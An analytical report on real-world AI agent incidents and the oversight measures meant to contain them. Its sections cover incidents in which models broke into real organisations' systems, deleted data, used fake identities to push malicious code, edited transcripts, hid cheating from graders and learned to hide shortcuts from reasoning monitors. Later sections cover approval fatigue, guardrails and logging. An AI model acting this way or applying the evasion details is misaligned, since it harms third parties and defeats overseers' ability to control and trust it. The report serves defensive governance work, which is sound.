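Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

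All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find hidden data on a simulated network. The same outside partner built the exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The prompts also left out which systems the models were allowed to attack, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by uploading a malicious package to the real PyPI site, the public store that supplies most Python software. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of the systems leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database.

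In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to break into its fictional target and attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. In the worst run, it downloaded users' data and deleted an account. An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It concluded that the internet was a replica, broke into an unrelated system and stopped only when it recognised a real company's name. Stopping was partly luck, because the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

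In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept it from stopping. The model then got into an unrelated machine and read someone's personal information.

Anthropic first described the three incidents it knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation, but it changed its view after further experiments. Researchers showed the evidence from the Mythos 5 incident, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

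The researchers also replayed the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger signs of a real network, just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original plan, although in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

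Opus 4.7 already treated its target as real, so more evidence of that made little difference, but evidence about permission mattered much more. In the unaltered replays, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

Instructions can lose their effect. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic tested this only when the model was close to taking a harmful action, but the result suggests that a rule given once at the start of a ten-hour task may not be enough. The exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between conditions, because other AI models did the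 grading and simulated some of the tool results.

In these results, Mythos 5 behaved badly on the real internet while writing that it was in a test. This complicates the agencies' warning about evaluation awareness, which usually raises the concern that a model will behave better in a test than in real use. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute to this behavior, because so much of it takes place in simulations that models may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The agencies' advice to train agents in simulation could therefore make agents more likely to mistake real use for a test.

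Simulation can also help solve the problem. Anthropic has exercises that give the model an impossible task and reward it only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these out of Mythos 5's training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazier, and employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a broader set of exercises averaged about 2.8.

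Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the problem was. They had never included a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. In a new simulated test of this kind, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake.

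Anthropic also built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flawed scoring carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of its production models did. This supports OpenAI's view that rewarding shortcuts during training helped cause the original incident.

### Fake identities in a British test

The UK AISI had a similar incident in late July, which it described in its August *Incident Report*. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and turning off the developers' cyber filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Mythos 5.

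According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). The five models other than Mythos 5 and Sol took none in 44 runs combined, but with so few runs, their average rate could still be as high as about 7%.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found that it caused no harm. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July because the model had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

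This was clearer deception than anything in Anthropic's four incidents, where the company found no attempts at concealment. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also overstepped in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation. They studied what models did and wrote during the task, and asked the models directly about its scope. Mythos 5 frequently wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though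 less prominently.

UK AISI's summary of the work, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), adds that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. But in Anthropic's replays, an explicit statement about a live host did stop the original plan. The two teams used different scenarios and wording, so their results don't directly conflict, but an operator can't count on one sentence to stop an agent in every situation.

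Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. If awareness explains it, the models may behave worse in real use than these results suggest.

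Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that everything around it is simulated. This is sensible, since Mythos 5 made a similar claim while targeting real people.

### What the incidents imply for ordinary use

| Case | Internet access | Cyber safeguards | Obstacle the agent faced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Blocked, until agents got around the block | Off | Many tasks that no model had solved |
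| Anthropic's four incidents | Open by mistake | Off | Targets that were unreachable or that the model couldn't crack |
| AISI's exercise | Open on purpose | Off | A hard task, and faulty prompts in some runs |
| Gym booking | Needed for the task | Not reported | A limit on how far ahead customers could book |

The missing safeguards make a large difference. In preliminary experiments, when OpenAI gave its models the harness and standing instructions from Codex, its coding product, their tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. Anthropic likewise found that the cyber filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it tested. Both companies were assessing their own products, but the effects are large enough to take seriously.

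Cyber filters would be less useful to an ordinary business, since a request to book a gym class contains nothing to trigger them. Anthropic's exercises triggered the filters from the start, probably because the instructions openly described hacking.

The incidents therefore can't show how often ordinary agents will overstep. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is outside testing, and Anthropic doesn't know how often the conditions that provoke it occur in real use. The incidents are more useful as evidence of what those conditions are. Few companies will switch off a model's safeguards, but most have broken links, expired passwords and tasks that nobody can complete within the rules. Many also have network settings that differ from their documentation.

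One simple precaution is to give agents a working way to end a task. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for quitting and a promise that it wouldn't be penalized for using it. When the replay started early, the model always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone. When the replay started later, while the model was working out whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The agencies advise configuring agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and these results support doing so early.

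Organisations also need to be more careful about testing than the guidance suggests. The agencies want developers to draw out the full range of an agent's abilities, and the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened during such tests. The guidance recommends testing in a sandbox but doesn't explain how to keep an agent from escaping through a service the sandbox shares with other systems. A company that tests an agent should keep real credentials out of its reach and block outbound connections at the network. The company should then try to bypass the block, since Anthropic's models had internet access even though they were told in their prompts that they didn't.

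## Guardrails and human approval

Testing won't find every way an agent can misbehave, so operators also need safeguards that stop harmful actions before they take effect. The patching scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is a useful test of these safeguards. An insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent obeys, and the company loses records that might have exposed the insider.

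### What each safeguard would catch

The agencies recommend giving agents explicit "do-not-do" rules. For example, an operator might write "never delete logs" in an agent's standing instructions. The LLM would probably refuse a direct request to delete the logs, but if asked to "clean them up", it might not count that as deletion and could empty the files.

A deny list names commands or locations that a program outside the model blocks. If the list covers the delete command for the log folder, the agent's first attempt to delete the logs fails, however the LLM interprets the request. But the agent could still write a script that replaces each log with an empty file. An allow list is safer because anything its author forgot to include stays blocked.

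An API is the set of requests that one program accepts from another, and an API-level policy restricts those requests. For example, the operator could give the agent a patching service that accepts only a device name and an approved patch number. The insider could not then delete a log through that service, however they worded their request. This protects the logs only if the agent has no other way to change them, and in the scenario it can write to them directly.

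The agencies also suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they run. It could flag log cleaning as unrelated to patching, even without a rule about it. However, it would need to check more than whether the user wanted the action. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewing agent that can approve even high-risk actions if the user has given enough authorisation. In the patching scenario, the user is the attacker, an insider who isn't in the privileged IT group, so the second agent would also need to check group membership.

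Requests to delete logs should go into quarantine until a person has reviewed and approved them. The patch can go ahead in the meantime. This check belongs in the system that stores the logs, because every deletion has to pass through that system, whatever command the agent uses.

The last safeguard is the person who reviews the request. A reviewer can judge almost nothing from "Run maintenance script on 400 devices", but most would refuse to "erase 90 days of firewall logs, with no backup, for someone outside IT". Coding agents usually ask for approval from the user who set the task, who in this case is the insider. The agencies never say that someone else must approve the request, which is a serious gap.

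An ordinary permission restriction would have been simpler than any of these safeguards. The agencies advise keeping agents in enclaves with no write access to logs, and an update agent rarely needs that access. The other safeguards are for cases where someone has set permissions wrongly or the agent does need a dangerous ability.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The agencies list "do-not-do" rules next to deny lists and "safety contracts" that agents can't override, but don't explain how much these differ. A model might not follow an instruction given only as text, whereas an enforced limit is checked by other software, which blocks the action even if the model attempts it.

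Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, ran into this difference when she connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, she explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness shortens the conversation to fit the model's input. Her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent started deleting messages and kept going after she told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records the case.

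If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete mail, every attempt would have failed, with or without the instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) uses the incident to make the same point. The documentation for OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex feature that replaces the human approver with a reviewing agent, separates sandbox limits from approval. Codex has the same network and file limits whether a person or an agent reviews its requests to go outside the sandbox.

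Enforced limits such as deny lists can't distinguish a log the company needs from one it doesn't, so instructions are still useful for judgements like that. But an operator should rely on enforced limits for the few actions that must never happen.

### Who decides when approval is needed

The agencies want system designers or operators to decide when an action needs human approval, and say they must not delegate that decision to the agent. Examples of actions that should need approval include system resets, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives a good reason for the rule. Developers optimise the agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure for it to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

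By contrast, when the agencies advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, they rely partly on the agent's judgement. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent can request extra reviews but can't skip required ones. The update agent could ask about an unfamiliar device whenever it was unsure, but it would always need approval to delete logs.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments, so its questions can't replace fixed checkpoints.

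Auto-review and Anthropic's auto mode both let a second model decide which actions go ahead. A strict reading of the agencies' rule would forbid this, because the second model is part of the agentic system. But the agencies also recommend having a second agent check tasks, so they probably don't object to the design itself. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to list the actions that always need a person's approval and let the model decide on the rest. Auto mode does something close to this for sending code or secrets outside the organisation. Its checker is designed never to approve such actions, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

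### Agreement among several agents

The agencies recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. The benefit of using several agents depends on how often they miss the same problems.

Suppose one checker misses 10% of harmful requests:

*share that both miss = 10% × share of those that the second also misses*

If the second checker also misses 10% of harmful requests, and its mistakes are independent of the first's, only 1% get past both. If it misses half of the requests the first one missed, 5% get past both.

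Models tend to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how models answered multiple-choice questions. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. These results may not carry over to approval decisions by current models, because they come from exam questions and older models. Still, the trend is a problem for the agencies' advice, because operators will want the most capable models as checkers.

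Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested something closer to checking an agent's work, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, which still left more than 40% undetected. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

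Another way to make checkers differ is to give them different information. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the documents it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and a malicious web page never reaches the checker. A quick filter first passes or flags each action, and only flagged actions get a slower review.

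The slower review cut the share of harmless actions that auto mode blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, in a small set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. In one example, the user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent took a drastic step the user hadn't mentioned. The insider's request to "clean up" the logs is just as vague.

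### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

The agencies want people to be able to watch an agent, interrupt it during a task and reverse its actions afterwards. An interruption has to work outside the model. Yue's messages went into the same conversation that the agent was already failing to follow. Ending the program or cancelling the agent's credentials would have worked whether or not the agent followed instructions.

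Even with a working stop button, a user may react too slowly to prevent damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged deletion by Claude Code. At that rate, about 466 files a second, a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost more than 4,600 files. A stop button is much more useful if the operator also limits how fast the agent can act.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause problems. If the update agent stops after 200 of 400 devices, the company has two software versions to support and half its devices remain exposed. The agencies recommend graceful degradation, which means keeping some functions running when others fail. The update agent might lose its ability to install patches but continue to report which devices need them.

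The agencies' fail-safe default is to stop when something is uncertain, and it should also apply when a reviewer doesn't answer. If a request arrives overnight and nobody responds, it should expire and count as a refusal. Auto mode has a similar default. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands control to the user, or ends the program if no user is present.

The agencies recommend versioning and rollback to return a system to known-good agent behaviour. An operator could use this to restore last week's model and instructions, but recovering files the agent had deleted would require a backup the agent can't reach. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. With a separate, tested backup, the same mistake would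 have delayed the show rather than left it unable to air.

### Five hours of review a day

Suppose an organisation's agents take 5,000 actions a day. The operator sends 2% of them to a person, who spends three minutes on each:

*5,000 × 0.02 × 3 minutes = 300 minutes = 5 hours*

Reviewing these actions takes up most of one employee's working day, and three minutes isn't long to work out what a firewall change will do. The total time depends heavily on the share of actions the operator sends for review.

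| Share needing review | Source of the figure | Reviews a day | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% | Codex actions outside the sandbox, at OpenAI | 360 | 18 hours |
| 2% | The example above | 100 | 5 hours |
| 0.8% | Actions that appeared irreversible, in Anthropic's data | 40 | 2 hours |
| 0.03% | Codex actions that still stopped for a person after Auto-review | 1.5 | 4.5 minutes |

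The OpenAI figures come from a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company. Of the 720 outside the sandbox, Auto-review approved 713 and denied seven. After those denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Anthropic's figure comes from nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, and Claude judged which were irreversible. Much of this activity is software development, so a hospital or a bank would need to collect its own figures.

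The five-hour total also assumes that the hundredth review is as careful as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous one falls by two percentage points with each request, down to a minimum of 20%. If that number is 50 and one person reviews all 100 requests in a row, a dangerous request at a random position has about a 76% chance of being caught. For the last ten requests, the chance is 20%.

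Under this model, sending more actions for review can make a system less safe. In a simulation with a limit of 25, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the operator sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and 57% when the operator sent everything. An attacker could exploit this by having the agent make many harmless requests before the harmful one. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the exact figures mean little, but experiments with real reviewers also show attention falling.

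### How carefully people review requests

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* took the earlier figure as an admission that human review wasn't working. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer might also approve 97% of them.

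Anthropic's controlled experiment is much stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also added little to the automatic check. They stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but those factors alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

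In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of these seven, or 32% excluding a fairly harmless call to confirm a flight. About a third of these participants let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

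Another group in the same experiment set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the agent then asked about actions beyond the task, they approved 67%. The rules therefore offered little protection, because most of them just postponed the decision.

Yan's participants refused far more often than Anthropic's testers. This may be because they saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, while the testers saw computer commands. The people and actions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

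Professionals admit to some of the same habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about permission requests. Of 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, since people tend to overstate how careful they are. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds".

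Many people eventually turn approval requests off. Newer Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had switched from approving actions to watching the agent work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was a factor in 80, and in 31 the request didn't show enough for the user to judge it. For example, a request to run a set-up script may look routine but not show what the script does.

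The agencies never mention approval fatigue, and come closest when they warn that agents can outpace human monitoring. This omission is the biggest weakness in their advice on human oversight, because an operator could follow every recommendation and still have a reviewer who approves nearly everything.

### Whether approval is worth keeping

Critics argue that human approval either becomes a formality or takes up the time the agent was supposed to save. The evidence supports both complaints. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that a human in the loop is useful only if they can independently see what is happening.

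The usual proposal for reducing review time is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences, which is close to what the agencies recommend. If about 0.8% of actions are irreversible, the daily review takes two hours rather than five. People also seem to pay more attention to serious requests: in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

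What users are asked to approve also matters. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plans probably had faults unrelated to safety, but the users had evidently read them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to simple approve-or-reject requests. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer uses auto mode for all his coding but switches back to manual review for work that affects other teams.

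The reply assumes that an operator can tell which actions are dangerous, but *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a shared folder on Monday and give a supplier access to that folder on Tuesday. Each step looks ordinary on its own, so the reviewer on Tuesday needs to see what the agent did on Monday.

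Reviewers may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had an LLM rate 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. It rated 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one. Real people may differ less, but the operator should still decide in advance which actions are high-risk.

On balance, the reply is right, as long as approval is rare and the reviewer has enough information to refuse. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though the automatic check did better in its own experiment. An operator can test its reviewers as that experiment did, by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that does nothing if approved. If the reviewers catch only one in seven, the operator should take the dangerous permission away from the agent.

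## Logs, monitoring and responsibility for what agents do

When a harmful action gets past both the guardrails and the reviewer, someone has to work out what happened and who should fix it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list accountability as a separate risk because the structure of an agentic system can make it hard to tell what caused an action.

### Why a wrong payment is hard to trace

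In the agencies' scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents work together on a task such as approving payments or updating records, and the result is wrong. Each agent made part of the decision, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. The organisation then struggles to explain the outcome, assign responsibility or show that it followed the rules.

The agencies don't give a detailed case, so suppose a company asks its agents to pay a cleaning contractor for May at the contract rate. An amendment in March cut that rate from £12,400 a month to £8,400, but the agents pay £12,400.

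The contract store, the harness, the approval system and the bank each log their own part in the payment. If the logs share no task number, an investigator has to match entries by time. With 40 tasks a minute and clocks that may be off by 30 seconds in either direction, an entry in the bank's log could belong to any of about 40 tasks.

Delegation makes monitoring harder because agents may start secondary tasks or sub-agents that the operator can't see. If a retrieval agent and its sub-agents use the same account, the contract store's log can't show which of them acted. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for Artifactory, the package service that the company's agents later broke into, so the credential alone couldn't identify an agent.

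Running the task again may not reproduce the mistake. The agencies put this down partly to randomness in the model and partly to changes in its input or surroundings. If an agent makes a certain mistake in 5% of runs, the chance that 20 replays all go well is:

*0.95^20 ≈ 0.36*

Twenty replays without an error are therefore weak evidence that the agent wasn't at fault. The agencies also warn that an agent with access to documents may still answer from what the model learned in training, often without indicating this.

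### A record that would explain it

In several parts of the guidance, the agencies advise logging the agent's identity, who made the request, the request itself, the sources the agent read, its tool calls and their results, any changes to its privileges, and any approvals. They want tool results in a form people can read, and a unified audit log of everything that passes between agents. They don't mention logging the model's version and standing instructions, but an investigator needs both to tell whether an update changed the agent's behaviour.

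With such a record, the invented payment might look like this:

| Time | Who acted | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| 08:52:10 | IT administrator | Removes the retrieval agent's access to the contract amendments folder |
| 10:14:03 | Buyer | Asks for the contractor's May payment at the contract rate |
| 10:14:09 | Planning agent | Asks the retrieval agent for the rate |
| 10:14:15 | Retrieval agent | Opens the original contract, which gives £12,400 |
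| 10:14:16 | Retrieval agent | Tries to open the amendments folder and gets "access denied" |
| 10:14:20 | Retrieval agent | Replies "£12,400" without mentioning the failed attempt |
| 10:14:31 | Payment agent | Asks for approval to "pay contractor at contract rate" |
| 10:21:40 | Finance manager | Approves the request |
| 10:21:44 | Payment agent | Pays £12,400, which the bank confirms |

The investigator can now see three faults: the administrator removed access that the agent needed, the retrieval agent left out the failed search, and the approval request omitted the amount. The model probably didn't invent the figure, since the record shows that it had just read £12,400 in a real contract. The record doesn't show why the retrieval agent left out the error, but the company can still fix that fault by having the harness report failed searches itself.

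For investigations like this, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which looks for causes in how a whole system works. It suits this case because each fault did little harm until it combined with the others. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) similarly warns that groups of agents bring risks that single agents don't.

### Keeping agents out of their own logs

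The agencies advise that agents should have no write access to logs. An operator can follow this advice by having the harness, or a gateway in front of each tool, write the entries under a separate account and send them to a system the agent can't reach. Even permission to add entries is risky, because an agent could insert false ones or bury a real one under thousands of others.

In OpenAI's July incident, some models tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader, partly by abusing compaction and planting malicious code in the grader's environment. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to alter records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors use.

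Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the AI safety group Redwood Research published a less reassuring outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that agents had researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete" their transcripts (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful alterations. These were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more skillful ones.

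The two findings are compatible if METR and OpenAI's monitors read different copies, or if OpenAI missed some of the changes. In either case, a company's only record shouldn't be a transcript that the agent can influence.

The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. If a payment agent reports paying £8,400 and the bank's record shows £12,400, the mismatch should raise an alarm. The comparison is unreliable if the agent can alter both sources.

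A comparison of records also linked OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the breach. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service.

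### Baselines and alarms

The agencies want operators to use baselines or fixed rules to detect unusual patterns and trigger alerts or pauses. A baseline describes an agent's normal behaviour. For example, a payment agent's baseline might be 40 to 60 payments a day, in office hours, to about 200 suppliers.

A baseline is misleading when the usual behaviour is no longer correct. If the cleaning contractor has received £12,400 every month for two years but is now owed £8,400, another payment of £12,400 looks normal and the correct amount may raise the alarm. A fixed rule that each payment must match its invoice would work much better.

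False alarms are another problem, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take 5,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones:

*real alerts a day = 5,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.45*

*false alerts a day ≈ 5,000 × 0.01 = 50*

About one alert in 112 is real, and every alert adds to the work of reviewers who may already be approving requests too quickly. Rules about rare and serious events are more useful. After the July incident, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. Most organisations rarely add administrators, so they can check every new one.

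Alerts also help only if someone acts on them. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later. It says its incident response leaders did not yet know how significant the agents' message board was.

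OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors find concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. An hour's delay would have left time to interrupt the Hugging Face intrusion, which took hours to spread, but not the alleged Claude Code deletion, which took less than two minutes. Actions that fast need to be paused automatically, with a person deciding afterwards whether to resume.

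### Too much text and too little visibility

The agencies acknowledge that comprehensive logs can be very large and full of repetition. Much of the repetition comes from the way agents work, since the harness typically sends the model the whole conversation again at each step. If a task has 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text), a log that stores the full input every time will contain:

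*2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens*

Storing only the new text at each step takes 100,000 tokens, about a twenty-fifth as much. This is one way to follow the agencies' advice on storage-efficient logging. The log must also record every compaction and the text that replaced the original. Otherwise, an investigator looking into a case like Summer Yue's deleted emails might wrongly assume that her instruction to wait was still in the model's context.

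Even well-organised logs can be too long for people to read. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) write that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and around 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Henry, the three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site, or about 72 transcripts each per day. The agencies sensibly recommend combining human review with automated analysis.

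Even complete logs of an agent's own activity can miss what its tools do. The agencies warn that tools may operate outside the monitored boundary, and that a compromised agent could use them to send data out unnoticed. One of OpenAI's agents asked an outside screenshot service to open a long web address containing a small program. The service's browser ran the program, which fetched data from Hugging Face and displayed it on a page. The agent read the data from the screenshot and recovered cloud storage credentials.

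A monitor covering only the agent's traffic would have recorded a request for a screenshot and a picture in reply. A filter that searches text for passwords would probably have missed the credentials in the picture. Operators can reduce this risk by allowing only tools whose suppliers provide their own logs and by sending every call through a gateway that records the full request.

### Checking the result

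The agencies say an agent's outputs are among the few concrete data points for monitoring its behaviour. They recommend checking critical facts against several sources and requiring agents to cite sources for key parts of an answer. In the payment example, a program could compare the amount with the invoice and the current contract before releasing the money. It could also reject any amount without a source, which would catch many invented figures.

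A citation alone wouldn't have prevented the overpayment, since the agent could have correctly cited the original contract. A second source wouldn't have helped if it was another copy of that contract, and neither would a second agent that read the same document.

Output checks also miss harm that doesn't change the result. For example, an agent could pay a supplier the right amount but also send the supplier's bank details to a stranger. Tool and network logs are more useful for finding a leak like this, though output checks suit errors such as the wrong rate.

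### Reading the model's reasoning

The agencies also want operators to monitor an agent's internal reasoning and flag differences between its stated intentions and its behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before acting, and this text can reveal a problem early. OpenAI found that its models' reasoning was very explicit about their attempts to deceive the grader. It says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

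OpenAI wasn't running that system on the tests at the time, because it had focused such monitoring on its own staff's coding agents. It also made this estimate in hindsight. Still, models are much easier to catch when they openly describe their plans, so the monitoring seems worthwhile.

Training can weaken this advantage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes it as a small run that was not part of any production model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

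If the signs of shortcuts in the solutions reflect how many the model took, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that counted only suspicious words would have shown an improvement while the problem got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change.

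The guidance doesn't warn about this, and some of its advice could make the mistake more likely. The agencies want developers to include security constraints in the training score, and they want monitoring data to inform rapid fixes. A developer might combine the two by training a model not to write whatever the monitor flags. It is safer to score the model's actions and leave its written reasoning out of training.

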